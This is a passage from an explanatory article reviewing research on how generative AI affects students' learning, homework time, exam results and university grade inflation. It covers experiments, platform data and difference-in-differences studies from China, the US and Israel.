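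Liu and colleagues count this study among the evidence limited by small samples, and its three groups had only about 18 people each. The brain recordings are also easy to over-interpret. A person who lets a chatbot write is doing less, so one would expect less brain activity during the task. Weaker connectivity at that point doesn't show that the person is less able to write an essay the following week.

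### Study time on a mathematics platform

In experiments like these, researchers decide when participants may use AI. To study what students do without such controls, Rismanchian and colleagues analysed 3.2 million records of students working on a topic between 2015 and 2025 in ALEKS, an online mathematics platform owned by the publisher McGraw Hill. Of these records, 1.2 million came from college students.

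They compared two kinds of problem. A student can paste a word problem into a chatbot and copy back the answer within seconds. A graph problem requires the student to read a plot and move things around on the screen, which was much harder to hand over to a chatbot. If students had merely become faster or lazier, their times should have fallen on both. The researchers used a difference-in-differences that lets the gap grow steadily as more students take up AI:

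average log time on a topic in a quarter = topic effect + quarter effect + β × (quarters since ChatGPT's release, for word problems only)

College students' time on word problems fell by 2.8% per quarter relative to graph problems (β = −0.0284), or about 27% over eleven quarters (plausible range 19% to 34%). The fall was 31% among high school students and 9% among middle school students. There was none among fifth-graders, who mostly work with an adult nearby. Before ChatGPT, college students had been getting slightly slower on word problems, so the older trend can't explain the drop.

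To check whether less time simply meant more efficient study, Rismanchian and colleagues examined a placement test on the same platform, which more than 400 American colleges and universities use to decide which mathematics course a new student may take. Some students take it under supervision and others take it alone. Time on word problems fell by 11.6% relative to graph problems among students who took the test alone, but did not change among those who were supervised.

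The same test also measured learning. It chooses one question in every 30 at random instead of matching it to the student's level. On these questions, under supervision, the odds of a correct answer to a word problem fell by 25% relative to graph problems. Odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, so if 60% of students used to get a problem right, a 25% fall would mean that about 53% now do. Without supervision the odds rose by 85%, which would raise 60% to about 74%. An instructor who saw only the unsupervised results would conclude that students were getting better at word problems.

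The most convincing part of the study is that scores fell under supervision and rose without it. A weaker intake, a change in the school curriculum or a platform update might explain falling scores, but it's hard to see why the effect of any of them would depend on supervision.

The estimate of 25% is much less certain than the fall in study time. It is based on 6,698 answers, and the plausible range is a fall of between 2% and 44%. The data begin in the summer of 2020, so the whole period before ChatGPT coincides with the pandemic and its aftermath. Study times and test results come from different groups of students, and the researchers never observed anybody using AI. Four of the five researchers work for McGraw Hill, and the fifth was once an intern there.

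Delegation causes a further problem on a platform like this one, which uses students' answers to choose what they study next. If a chatbot supplies the answers, the software overestimates what the student knows and moves them on to harder material before they are ready.

### Better homework and the same exam in a proof course

*Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (Chen, Judicke and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in an undergraduate course on writing mathematical proofs at Carnegie Mellon University. The researchers randomly gave 75 students access to an AI support system after the first midterm exam and 78 others access after the second. The system included a chatbot told to give hints and avoid complete answers, and a tool that commented on a proof only after the student had submitted an attempt.

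While only the first group had access, it scored 2.56 points higher on homework, on a scale of roughly 100. On the second midterm, which everyone took without AI, its adjusted score was 2.47 points lower, a difference that could be due to chance. The plausible range runs from 5.6 points lower to 0.7 points higher, so a gain as large as human tutors achieve, 0.3 standard deviations, is very unlikely. That gain would have been 3.6 points if scores varied as much as on the first midterm, where the standard deviation was about 12 points.

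The result applies to this system, not to AI in general, because the course did not stop either group from using other chatbots for homework, and many students without early access presumably used them.

Once everybody had access, students who sent 100 more messages to the chatbot scored about 3 points lower on the third midterm than others with the same earlier score and the same confidence. Some of this gap may come from struggling students asking for more help, since students who were less confident at the start sent more messages. Adjusting for one earlier exam and one questionnaire can't fully remove that effect. However, weaker students also used the feedback tool more, and use of that tool, which required an attempt first, was not linked to lower scores.

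The transcripts show how a tutor with guardrails can still end up doing a student's work. One student asked for a solution, received a formula with an invitation to check it, and replied, "Could you do the next step". The formula was also wrong, because the chatbot had swapped two terms. Another student, counting the five-card hands with exactly two jacks, left out those in which two of the other cards share a rank. The chatbot wrongly said that the method counted some hands twice. The model dated from August 2024, and current ones make far fewer mistakes of this kind. Chen and colleagues nevertheless advise against using an open-ended chatbot as a tutor and recommend tools that respond to a student's own attempt.

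### Chinese secondary schools: 26,811 pupils

The largest estimate of harm comes from secondary schools in China, and there is no comparable estimate for universities. *The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026) followed 26,811 pupils in grades 7 to 12 for up to 30 months. They were about 90% of all secondary pupils in one county in central China. A digital platform recorded their homework scores and how long each assignment took. The local education bureau supplied their results in monthly closed-book exams and in the entrance exams for senior high school and university.

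In June 2025 the bureau asked the pupils when they had first used generative AI. Almost none had used it in 2022, but about 80% had by the time of the survey, mostly Chinese chatbots such as Doubao and DeepSeek. Because pupils started in different months, the researchers could run a separate difference-in-differences for each starting month, comparing those pupils with the ones who never started, and average the results.

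| Six to ten months after starting to use AI | Change compared with pupils who never used it |
|---|---|
| Homework score | up 18% |
| Time per homework assignment | down 19 minutes, from 64 |
| Monthly closed-book exam score | down 20% |

The percentages are relative to the average before AI use, so a pupil who would have scored 100 on that scale scored about 80 on the exams. This is a fall of 1.4 SD, which is very large for education research. The effect in SD is this large partly because an average over seven to nine subjects varies less between pupils than a score in one subject. In mathematics alone, the fall was 22%, or 0.84 SD, which is still nearly three times the benefit of good human tutoring.

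The losses grew over about six months and then levelled off, probably because pupils needed time to learn how to get homework done with a general chatbot. On the entrance exams, which cover several years of material, the full loss took two years to appear and was 24% for the senior high school exam and 18% for the university exam. Averaged over everyone who had used AI, including recent starters, the loss was about 7%.

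Losses were largest in politics, geography and the other social subjects (27%) and smallest in Chinese (9%). Pupils who used AI for less than an hour a week lost 5%, and those who used it for five hours or more lost 30%. The best pupils lost 24% and the weakest 16%. The loss five months after starting fell from about 25% for pupils who reached that point in early 2023 to 16% by June 2025, so pupils or teachers may be adapting.

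### Pupils who finished too fast

Strömberg and colleagues could not see what pupils typed into their chatbots, so they inferred from homework times whether pupils were delegating the work. Pupils who had never used AI almost always needed at least 50 minutes for an assignment, and those who took longer got better homework and exam scores. Among pupils who had used AI for more than five months, 81% finished in under 50 minutes. These fast pupils got very high homework scores, about as high as chatbots achieve on similar questions, and very low exam scores.

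Pupils who used AI but still spent 50 to 65 minutes on their homework did as well on exams as pupils who never used AI. Their higher homework scores suggest that they did use it, and they had not been better pupils beforehand. This fits the idea that AI harms learning only when it replaces the work. It isn't proof, because pupils chose how long to spend, and those who kept working may have had stricter parents or a clearer idea of how to study with AI. The researchers say that the link between time and exam scores should not be read as causal.

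Homework scores therefore become misleading for teachers. Among AI users with above-average homework scores, those who scored higher on homework scored lower on exams. A teacher could also easily miss the decline, because a fall of this size in one subject is not very unusual and is alarming only when all of a pupil's subjects are considered together. Across the county, average exam scores had fallen by only 3.4% by June 2024, when most pupils had not yet started using AI.

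### Were the non-users a fair comparison?

Students were not randomly assigned to use AI, so the result depends on whether the minority who never started show how the others would have done without it. The two groups seem comparable. They had nearly the same exam scores in September 2022 and similar family incomes, ages and backgrounds, and their scores moved together for ten months before the users started.

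By June 2025, though, pupils who had never tried a chatbot were unusual, and the records don't include their reasons. Some may have had parents who limited their phone use. A pupil might also get a first smartphone in the same month as first using a chatbot. The phone also brings games and videos, and the method would attribute their effects to AI. A phone alone can't explain why homework scores went up, so this is at most a partial explanation.

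Such explanations remain possible because exam scores fell 20%, while the time saved on homework was only two to three hours a week, or 5% to 6% of total study time. Strömberg and colleagues reply that practising answers teaches more than other kinds of study, that pupils who delegate weekend homework probably delegate other tasks too, and that those who skip practice get less out of lessons. All of this is plausible but untested in their data.

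They also considered whether pupils turn to AI because something else has gone wrong, such as an illness or a loss of interest. They found that large falls hardly ever happened without AI. Of 212,370 comparable changes among pupils not using it, only four were falls of 12% or more. This makes it unlikely that such problems explain the result. But four is surprisingly few for pupils across a whole county, even with scores averaged over many exams, and real exam results usually vary more.

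Pupils reported their starting dates from memory, in some cases more than two and a half years later, although teachers had told them to look up when they registered their accounts. If many pupils had given a date that was too late, their scores should have started to fall before the reported date, and they didn't. The entrance exam results are weaker evidence than the monthly ones because the records hold only one or two per pupil, too few to check for an earlier trend.

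The direction of the effect is therefore more believable than its size. As with the trial in Türkiye, the pupils' age makes it hard to generalise to universities, but there is reason to expect a larger effect there. The Chinese pupils spent 35 hours a week in class and seven to nine hours on their main homework, while university students are supposed to do most of their work outside class, where they can delegate far more of it to AI.

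### A trial in which AI helped

*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, by Contractor and Reyes, reports a trial at Middlebury College in spring 2025 whose results contrast with these. The researchers gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic (blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing) and write an essay of about 500 words on it. They randomly assigned each student to a room with a ChatGPT account already logged in or to one where AI was banned and students could use Google, Wikipedia and the library. Two supervisors watched each room. Afterwards everyone took a short test without help. About a week later they took a longer test and wrote another essay on the same topic, again without help. The researchers had not told them about this follow-up.

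| | With AI in the first session | Without AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test straight afterwards | 63.5% | 56.3% | 7.2 points (0.28 SD) |
| Test a week later | 53.9% | 50.0% | 3.9 points (0.21 SD) |

An effect of 0.28 SD is close to that of human tutoring, and it came from an ordinary chatbot with nothing to stop it from giving answers. The students who had AI also wrote somewhat better essays a week later without it. They had spent about the same total time as the others, but more of it reading and searching and less of it writing, and they enjoyed the task more.

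The later gains on both the test and the essay are only borderline significant. The immediate gain is also uncertain, because more students in the AI group broke the rules during the test in the first session. Contractor and Reyes estimate that this accounts for around a fifth of the immediate gain, which drops to 0.15 SD when they leave out students who admitted breaking the rules. Nobody broke the rules in the second session.

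About 70 students used the ChatGPT account. A research assistant read their conversations and found that 61% had used it for tutoring, 9% had delegated the writing to it, and 27% had done both. On the first essay, those who delegated scored 1.5 SD above the control group. A week later, writing alone, they scored 0.14 SD below it, and their test scores were also lower than the control group's, though not significantly. Students who had used AI as a tutor still scored 0.24 SD above the control group on the test. The students who delegated clearly lost their advantage on the essay, since a chatbot had written much of the first one. But there were only about six of them, and they chose for themselves how to use AI, so it is unclear whether they learned less than students without AI.

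Students without AI guessed that it would have raised their score on the later test by 25.5 points, more than six times the actual gain. Those who had been allowed to use it guessed 3.0 points, which is about right. Students may therefore start to rely on AI because they expect far too much from it. Trying it in a controlled trial seems to correct this, but few students get the chance.

### A model of tutoring and delegation

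Contractor and Reyes built a small economic model to explain how the same chatbot can both help and harm. In their model, a student can use AI as a tutor and also have it write the essay, and still learns something from whatever work they do. Davies's model of course design instead assumes that a student who delegates a task learns nothing from it.

The student decides how much effort to put into research (reading and searching) and into writing. Both build knowledge, and knowledge improves the essay. With every weight in the model set to 1, as the researchers do for their own illustration, this gives

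knowledge = (1 + t) × research + writing

own essay = writing + knowledge

payoff = knowledge + essay − (research² + writing²)/2.

Here t is how much a tutor adds to each unit of research, and it is 0 without AI. The last term is the cost of effort. A student who delegates hands in the AI's essay, so their own work doesn't affect its quality, and their only reason to work is that they value knowledge for itself. The figures below assume t is 0.5.

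| | Research effort | Writing effort | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| AI as tutor, student writes the essay | 3 | 3 | 7.5 |
| AI as tutor, AI writes the essay | 1.5 | 1 | 3.25 |
| AI only writes the essay | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Delegation removes the pressure of the essay, which lowers knowledge from 5 units to 2 even without a tutor. It also halves the tutor's benefit, from 2.5 units to 1.25, because a student who does less research has less for the tutor to improve. In this example, the tutor would have to double the return to research (t = 1) for a student who delegates to learn as much as one without any AI.

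The model also explains why a student would hand in a worse essay than they could write. At t = 0.5, the student's own essay would have a quality of 10.5, but they delegate once the AI's reaches about 7.4, because the effort saved makes up for the lower quality. If the student valued knowledge twice as much, the AI's essay would have to reach about 11.6 before they delegated. Basing grades more on unaided tests would have a similar effect, because it would give students another reason to want the knowledge. The threshold falls if the student also values the time saved, as one with a job or other deadlines would.

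The researchers designed the model to fit their findings, so it organises the results but does not independently test them. It predicted that an advantage from delegating work to AI should vanish when students work unaided, while an advantage from tutoring should last, and the conversations and tests roughly matched this. The model is less informative about who delegates. Students who delegated had started with higher test scores than those who used AI as a tutor. The researchers can explain this by supposing that better students get better essays out of a chatbot, but they could probably have explained the opposite result too.

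### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from whether a study fixed the time students spent working. Contractor and Reyes put students in a room for 35 minutes with little else to do. Finishing early gained them nothing, so AI could only change how well they used the time. At home, students can stop when the work is done, and the records from China and ALEKS show that many do.

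Suppose a student learns 10% more per hour with AI but studies for 27% fewer hours, which is how much time on word problems fell among college students. They would learn 1.10 × 0.73, or about 80%, of what they would have learned without AI. With a 10% gain per hour, they learn more overall only if they cut their hours by less than about 9%. The 10% is only an illustration, but AI can make every hour of study better and still leave students knowing less. Contractor and Reyes likewise don't take their trial to mean that widespread AI use will raise learning overall.

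| | Study time | Unaided test | Reason to do well on it | Result of AI use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Own pace, about 15 minutes | Immediately | None in pay | Worse |
| Contractor and Reyes | Up to 35 minutes, same for both groups | Immediately and after a week | Tickets for a cash lottery | Better |
| Chen and colleagues | Own pace, several weeks | Next midterm | Course grade | No clear difference |
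| Rismanchian and colleagues | Own pace, years | Placement test | Choice of first course | Worse on word problems |
| Strömberg and colleagues | Own pace, months or years | Monthly and entrance exams | School and university places | Much worse |

What people used AI for also matters. In the corrected fractions trial, Middlebury's conversations and the Chinese homework times, those who got answers did worse afterwards than those who got help, but people had chosen for themselves how to use the AI. Better evidence comes from experiments that steer randomly chosen people towards one use of the same tool. Contractor and Reyes found six of these. In four, including the one in Türkiye, people steered towards working with the AI scored 0.13 to 0.78 SD higher on a later test than those left to use it as they liked. In one of the other two, students learned no more from the programming tutor Iris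 than from ChatGPT. In the other, written advice led students to paste in fewer questions but did not raise their exam scores.

The length of the follow-up does not neatly explain the differences in results, since Liu and colleagues found harm within minutes and Contractor and Reyes found a benefit after a week. It matters more for detecting habits. In a short trial, the researchers choose the tool, explain it and put it on the screen. Pupils in China took about half a year to work out how to delegate most of their homework, and the harm to their exam scores grew as they got better at it. A trial lasting an hour or a week would end before this began.

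Knowing that an unaided exam is coming does not seem to be enough to make students do the work themselves. The Chinese pupils faced exams that would decide which school or university they could attend, yet most of them seem to have delegated their homework. Most of the Middlebury students, who knew that the researchers would test them on the topic and reward correct answers, asked for explanations. One difference is that the Middlebury students took their first test within the hour, while the pupils' homework was due after the weekend and the entrance exam might be two years off. The pupils also may not have known how much delegation was harming their learning, since their homework scores were going up.

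## 2025 to 2026: what happened to university grades

Homework did not decide which university the Chinese pupils attended, so their rising homework scores brought them little benefit. University homework, however, often counts towards the final grade, so students who delegate it to AI should get better grades even if they learn less.

However, grades were rising long before chatbots. Chirikov cites figures from Harvard College, where 24% of grades were As in 2005 and 60.2% were in 2025. Three groups of researchers have tried to work out how much AI has added to this trend, using the records of large universities in Israel, Texas and Michigan. The groups using the Israeli and Texas records concluded that AI had inflated grades, but the group using the Michigan records found no reliable sign of it.

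### Telling learning from delegation

If students learn more because chatbots explain things to them, they should do better on in-person exams as well as take-home work, and grades should rise in every kind of course. If chatbots do the work for them, grades should rise mainly in courses where take-home work counts. All three groups tested this with a difference-in-differences comparison of AI-exposed courses and others.

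The test can err in two ways. A student who gets a chatbot's comments on five drafts may learn to write better, but a chemistry exam won't measure that, so the improvement would appear only in take-home courses and look like delegation. Delegation may also leave students badly prepared for exams. If grades in exam-based courses fall as a result, the gap between the two kinds of course widens even though take-home grades have not changed.

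### Israel: gains at the bottom

Hausman, Rigbi and Weisburd (2026), in *Generative AI's Impact on Student Achievement and Implications for Worker Productivity*, studied about 36,000 students at a leading Israeli university, from four years before ChatGPT's release to two years after. They counted a course as exposed if at least 40% of its grade came from presentations or work done at home, and as unexposed if at most 10% did. Most students took both kinds of course, so the researchers could compare the same student's grades in both.

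Grades in exposed courses rose by about 1.0 point out of 100 in 2022–23 relative to other courses, and by 1.5 points in 2023–24. The summary range is 0.6 to 1.3 points because the estimates shrink under stricter comparisons. When each exposed course was matched with an unexposed one of similar size, type and department, the gain was about 0.6 points in the first year and 0.5 in the second. Neither matched estimate is statistically significant at the 5% level.

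Lower grades rose the most. The grade at the 25th percentile of a course (the level that a quarter of the class falls below) rose by 3.0 points in the first year and 2.4 in the second, and the chance of failing fell by about 30%. At the 75th percentile, where the average grade was already 94, the rise was under one point and could be due to chance. Exposed courses that graded to a fixed distribution also showed no clear gain. The distribution in those courses stays the same whatever students hand in, so a flat average doesn't show whether they used AI.

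Hausman and colleagues also estimated the gain per student who actually used AI. In their survey of 91 students, 28% had begun using it for coursework by July 2023 and 79% by July 2024. Dividing each year's rise in grades by the share of users gives 3.5 points per user in the first year and 1.9 in the second. The researchers suggest that early adopters were better at using AI. But if part of the first year's rise had another cause, that would also explain why the gain in grades grew by only half while the number of users nearly tripled. If each user gained the same amount in both years, the two results would imply about 1.0 point per user and 0.7 points that had nothing to do with AI. Two yearly results and a survey of 91 students are too little data to tell which explanation is right.

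### Texas: more A grades in writing courses

Chirikov followed the 319 Texas courses through every autumn from 2018 to 2025, covering 507,076 enrolments. He used a language model to list the tasks required in each course's autumn 2022 syllabus, published before ChatGPT existed. He defined a course's exposure to AI as the share of those tasks that involved writing or coding. This is almost entirely a measure of writing, because only 6.6% of the courses had any coding tasks, and the estimate for coding alone is too imprecise to use.

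The share of A grades rose by an estimated 13 percentage points more in courses with only writing or coding tasks (an exposure of 1) than in courses with none (an exposure of 0). That is about 30% of the 2022 level of 44%. The press reported the 13-point figure, which is easy to misread because the average course had an exposure of 0.24, for which the same estimate implies a rise of about 3 points (0.24 × 13). In Chirikov's simpler comparison of courses that had any such task with courses that had none, the difference was 4 points.

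The extra A grades came mostly from students who would otherwise have received an A− or a B+. Axios' *The ChatGPT era prompts a boom in A-graded coursework* quotes Chirikov as saying, "We have a C student who is now an A student", but his paper gives little support for this, because the share of C grades barely changed and his records count grades per course without following individual students. Grades shifted at the bottom of the distribution in Israel and at the top in Texas. This may reflect different grading customs, since nearly half of the Texas grades were already A's and few students failed.

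### The triple difference

Higher grades in writing courses could still mean that AI taught students to write, or that stronger students had started choosing those courses. To separate these explanations from students having AI do their work, Chirikov added a third comparison, between courses where homework made up more than 30% of the grade (the median) and courses where it made up less. Better writers should also do better on essays written in class, while a chatbot can write only the essays done at home.

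The numbers in this table are invented to show the arithmetic.

| Invented example: share of A grades | Before ChatGPT | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little homework, few writing tasks | 40% | 43% | +3 |
| Little homework, many writing tasks | 42% | 46% | +4 |
| Much homework, few writing tasks | 45% | 49% | +4 |
| Much homework, many writing tasks | 46% | 60% | +14 |

Writing courses gained 1 point more than the others among courses with little homework (4 − 3), and 10 points more among courses with a lot of homework (14 − 4). The triple difference is 10 − 1 = 9 points. If AI had taught students to write, the writing courses' extra gain would have been similar in both groups, and the triple difference would be near zero.

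In the real data, full exposure raised the share of A grades by 1.7 percentage points in courses with little homework, which is indistinguishable from zero, and by a further 16.1 points in courses with much homework. The plausible range for that further rise is about 4 to 29 points. A general improvement in writing, or a move of strong students into writing courses, would not explain why the rise was concentrated in courses with much homework, and enrolment in exposed courses did not change detectably. Something else may have changed after 2022 in courses that combined writing with heavy homework, such as instructors becoming more lenient there than elsewhere. Some students may also have learned more from essays they wrote at home with a chatbot's help, in ways that short in-class work didn't reveal.

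As a placebo test, Chirikov repeated the analysis using the share of tasks that were oral presentations, which should show no effect because AI cannot give a presentation for a student. He found no significant change in grades. The estimate was a rise of 6 percentage points in the share of A grades, with a plausible range from a fall of 12 to a rise of 24. An effect as large as the one for writing is well within that range, so the test is weaker support than it sounds.

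### Michigan: an effect that depends on the pandemic

For *Generative AI Availability, Grades, and Student Satisfaction at a Large University*, Zumel Dumlao, Wang and colleagues (2026) assembled the records of 138,386 students from autumn 2016 to autumn 2025 at a large public university in the American Midwest, apparently their own, the University of Michigan. They defined a course's exposure to generative AI as the share of the final grade that came from open-notes exams or from work an instructor does not observe, such as homework, essays and projects. A language model estimated this share from the syllabi. On 525 syllabi that people had also coded, its estimates were off by about 6 percentage points on average. The main analysis covers the 1,391 courses with a 2019 syllabus that ran both before and after ChatGPT's release.

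They chose 2019 because it was the last year before Covid-19, which turned exams into take-home work and probably made instructors mark more leniently. Since campuses were still recovering when ChatGPT appeared, any comparison of "before" and "after" has to assume something about how much of the pandemic's effect was left in 2023. Zumel Dumlao and colleagues made the assumption explicit:

AI effect = b₁ − λ × b₂

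Here b₁ is how much the grade gap between fully exposed and unexposed courses changed from before the pandemic to after ChatGPT's release, b₂ is how much it changed during the pandemic, and λ is the share of the pandemic change that lasted. On the American four-point scale (A is 4.0, B is 3.0), b₁ was 0.010 and b₂ was −0.060. b₂ was negative because grades rose more in exam-based courses than in take-home courses, perhaps because the exams had moved online too.

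If the pandemic's effect had vanished by 2023 (λ = 0), the estimated effect of AI on grades is 0.010 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. If all of the pandemic's effect lasted (λ = 1), the estimate is 0.071 points, which is statistically significant. If half lasted, it is about 0.04. The researchers do not choose one of these assumptions, and they treat an effect as established only if it holds at both ends of this range. For average grades, the lower end seems more plausible because the gap that opened in 2020 had closed by 2022.

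Even the higher estimate is small, with an upper limit of 0.109 points in a course graded entirely on take-home work. The step from a B to a B+ is 0.3 points, so Zumel Dumlao and colleagues rule out an average effect of half a step in such a course. In a course of average exposure, the limit is about 0.06 points. Grades across all courses were about 0.14 points higher after ChatGPT's release than before the pandemic.

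Unlike in Israel, failure rates did not change under either assumption. Students who had arrived with weaker records did not gain more than the others.

The share of A grades is harder to interpret. If the pandemic's effect faded, exposure raised the share by 10.7 points, close to the 13 in Texas. If the effect lasted, the estimated increase is 3.0 points and could be due to chance. The larger estimate looks less convincing because the share of A grades in take-home courses had been growing steadily relative to other courses since 2016, and that trend levelled off after ChatGPT's release instead of speeding up.

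The limit of 0.109 also depends on the assumption that grades in the two kinds of course would otherwise have moved in parallel. When the researchers allowed the gap to drift by as much as it had before the pandemic, the plausible range for the average effect widened to between −0.53 and +0.58 points, which rules out almost nothing. The syllabi come from an archive run by one of the university's colleges, and uploading is voluntary for most instructors. The archive doesn't represent business, computer science or nursing, and computer science students have had some of the best opportunities to delegate work to AI. Instructors who upload their syllabi may also be more likely to redesign their assignments.

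### Why the studies disagree

| | Israel | Texas | Michigan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | Hausman and colleagues | Chirikov | Zumel Dumlao and colleagues |
| What makes a course exposed | At least 40% of the grade from home work or presentations | Share of tasks that involve writing or coding | Share of the grade from unobserved or open-notes work |
| Syllabus used | Each year's own | Autumn 2022 | 2019 |
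| Pandemic years | Part of the "before" period | Part of the "before" period | Estimated separately |
| Rise in average grade, more exposed against less exposed courses (4-point scale) | 0.04 to 0.10 | 0.03 | −0.02 to 0.05 |

The three measures of exposure can classify the same course in opposite ways. A calculus course graded on weekly problem sets is highly exposed by the Michigan measure but hardly exposed by the Texas one, because problem sets involve neither essays nor code. A history course graded on in-class essays is highly exposed by the Texas measure but hardly exposed by the Michigan one. Presentations count as exposed in Israel, as supervised work in Michigan and as the placebo in Texas. Reclassifying them as unexposed changes the Israeli results little.

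The results also depend on when researchers measure exposure. In the main Israeli analysis, a course can change groups from one year to the next. Exposed courses there averaged 90 and the others 84. If a generous instructor replaces an exam with an essay in 2023, the course's high grades move into the exposed group and raise its average, even if no student uses a chatbot. Zumel Dumlao and colleagues point out that the Israeli effect disappears when researchers fix exposure at its level from before ChatGPT. But a course that had switched to supervised exams by 2023 then still counts as exposed, which dilutes any effect. The Israeli estimate is closer to what AI did to grades where instructors still set take-home work, while the Michigan estimate is closer to what happened in courses that relied on such work in 2019, whether or not they kept it.

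The pandemic accounts for some of the rest. Chirikov's result did not change when he left out autumn 2020, and he found that grades in more and less exposed courses had not detectably drifted apart before ChatGPT. But such checks can miss slow trends. In the Michigan data, the usual test has only a 50% chance of detecting a steady drift large enough to produce an apparent effect of 0.12 grade points, the size of the Texas estimate for full exposure.

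The last row of the table puts the results on a common scale, as Zumel Dumlao and colleagues did. Israel has a range because there is no exact way to convert a 100-point scale to a four-point one. The estimates are similar in size, and most of the Michigan results for average grades are not statistically distinguishable from the other two. The researchers differ on whether such an effect is large. Hausman and colleagues note that one extra point can lift a student with a B+ into the A range, while Zumel Dumlao and colleagues describe effects of this size as too small to count as an erosion of grades.

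Both can be right, because an average doesn't show how the gain is divided. The average rises by 1 point if every student gains 1 point, but also if a fifth of them gain 5 points and the rest gain nothing. In the second case, some students would overtake others who had done their own work, and some who would have failed would pass. The drop in failures in Israel looks more like the second case than like a small gain for everyone.

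### What instructors changed

Grades could have stayed flat even with students delegating whatever they could to AI, if instructors had moved marks from essays to exams. Zumel Dumlao and colleagues checked this by tracking the share of the final grade that came from exposed work in the courses students took. Before the pandemic, the median share was half or less. It rose to nearly 100% in autumn 2020, fell to about 60% by autumn 2022, and then stayed between 50% and 63%.

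Instructors were therefore moving away from take-home work, but most of this shift was a return to pre-pandemic practice that began before ChatGPT. The trend did not visibly change when ChatGPT arrived, and the median was still above its earlier level in early 2025. The most exposed courses appear to have cut back on take-home work later in 2025, though fewer syllabi were available for that year. Syllabi also don't show some changes, since an instructor can keep an essay at 40% of the grade but make it more demanding, have students write part of it in class, or mark it more strictly.

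Of the 81 instructors Hausman and colleagues surveyed in Israel, 38% had changed nothing in response to AI, and another 30% said they had increased graded work in class. The researchers couldn't find that increase in the university's records. Some universities have since changed faster. At Princeton, the number of scheduled take-home final exams fell from 168 in spring 2025 to 49 in spring 2026, according to *What exam scores can and cannot prove about unauthorized AI assistance* (2026). That drop came after the period covered by the Michigan data.

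### Do grades still sort students?

Average grades could stay the same even if more of the good grades went to weaker students. To check for this, Zumel Dumlao and colleagues compared students' grades with their scores on two admissions tests, the SAT and the ACT. Before the pandemic, a student who scored 100 points higher on the SAT than a classmate earned on average 0.21 more grade points in the same course. If students with lower scores had used AI to catch up, this link should have weakened most in take-home courses.

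The link between test scores and grades did not weaken detectably more in courses exposed to AI than in unexposed ones. The estimated extra weakening in fully exposed courses was between 0.007 and 0.016 points, and the researchers rule out anything above 0.035, or a sixth of the original link. Test scores did become less predictive over the period, but in all kinds of course, perhaps partly because applicants from 2021 onwards could choose not to submit them. Among students who had entered by autumn 2020, the researchers again found no extra weakening in exposed courses.

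This is reassuring about how grades rank students, but not about the skills students gain. An SAT score measures what a student could do before university. If everyone in a class had a chatbot write their essays, the better-prepared students might give it better instructions and catch more of its mistakes. The class's grades would then still track SAT scores, although nobody had practised writing.

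In a more direct comparison, Hausman and colleagues ranked the same students in exam-based courses and in take-home courses, and found that the two rankings disagreed more often after ChatGPT's release. They present this only as supporting evidence. Some disagreement is normal, for example because some students are better at essays than at exams, so only the increase could point to AI use. A change in the type of take-home work could also explain part of that increase.

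### What a weaker signal would cost

An employer reading a transcript wants to know how likely it is that an applicant with an A can do the work alone. In an invented class of 100, 40 students write well unaided. Before AI, 32 of them and 12 of the other 60 get an A, so an applicant with an A has a 73% chance of being a good writer (32 of 44). If delegating work to AI raises these numbers to 36 and 24, the chance falls to 60% (36 of 60). Those 16 extra A's are close to the largest effect in Texas, which is for a course made up entirely of writing tasks with a lot of homework. The Texas estimate for an average course implies only 3 extra A's. If these are split between the two groups in the same proportions, the chance falls only to about 70%.

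Averages like these are little help to an employer, because a transcript doesn't show which courses relied on take-home work. An A in a seminar looks the same as an A in a course with a supervised final, and nothing on the transcript distinguishes a student who paid for a better chatbot from one who used none. Chirikov expects employers and graduate programmes to choose less suitable candidates or to pay for tests of their own. This would also hurt good students who did their own work, since their grades would no longer set them apart. In discussions that England's higher-education regulator, the Office for Students, held with more than 300 students and staff in 2026, some described classmates who finished assessed work in minutes with a chatbot and got marks comparable to those of students who had worked unaided, according to EconoTimes' *England Regulator Urges Universities to Make AI-Era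 Grades Reliable*.

Students rely on grades too. A student who gets an A in introductory programming with a chatbot's help may reasonably conclude that they are good at it, stop practising, and sign up for a harder course with a supervised exam. Chirikov warns that students who overestimate their mastery will neglect basic skills. He cites an earlier study of schools, which found that teachers who graded generously lowered their pupils' later test scores and lifetime earnings. Unlike those pupils, whose teachers raised their grades, a student who delegates work to a chatbot at least knows that it helped. But that knowledge may not protect them much, since the students at Middlebury greatly overestimated how much AI would help them learn.

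Hausman and colleagues ran the only study that has tried to see whether such students struggle later. They looked at students who had taken an exposed introductory course in their first year while ChatGPT was available. In second-year courses with take-home work, these students scored 0.9 points higher than expected. In courses without it, they scored 0.5 points lower, but the plausible range runs from 1.2 points lower to 0.2 higher. The gap was 9 points before the researchers adjusted for differences between courses, so a slight error in that adjustment could account for the entire half-point.

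### What grades cannot show about learning

A course grade reflects the student's skill, any help they had, and the instructor's standards, and no comparison of grades fully separates the three. Chirikov told Times Higher Education that rising grades don't automatically mean something is wrong, and that flat grades don't show that the assessment is valid. An instructor who gives A's to the best 30% of every class will give the same number of A's if the whole class learns half as much.

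The difference-in-differences method also cannot detect changes that affect both kinds of course equally. If chatbots' explanations helped every student equally, or if chatbots distracted every student equally, the three studies would report no effect. At Michigan, students' ratings of how much a course had advanced their understanding did not change detectably in exposed courses, but these ratings don't show whether students learned more or less, because students can feel that they have understood something without being able to do it.

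Only work done without AI, such as the unaided tests in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* and the supervised placement tests on the mathematics platform ALEKS, can show what students have learned. Few universities could find such evidence in their own records, because they store one grade per course and seldom ask the same question under supervision two years in a row.

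## 2026: the return to supervised exams and small-group tutorials

In spring 2026, students in an economics course at Brown University took a take-home exam in March and a supervised one at the end of term, allowing a comparison of the same students that grade records usually lack. Roberto Serrano, who had taught at Brown for 34 years, normally examined his welfare economics course in person. In December 2025 a gunman had killed two students on campus and wounded nine. Because some students were still too distressed to sit in a classroom, Serrano made the midterm a take-home exam. It was closed-book, and students had eleven hours for questions meant to take two.

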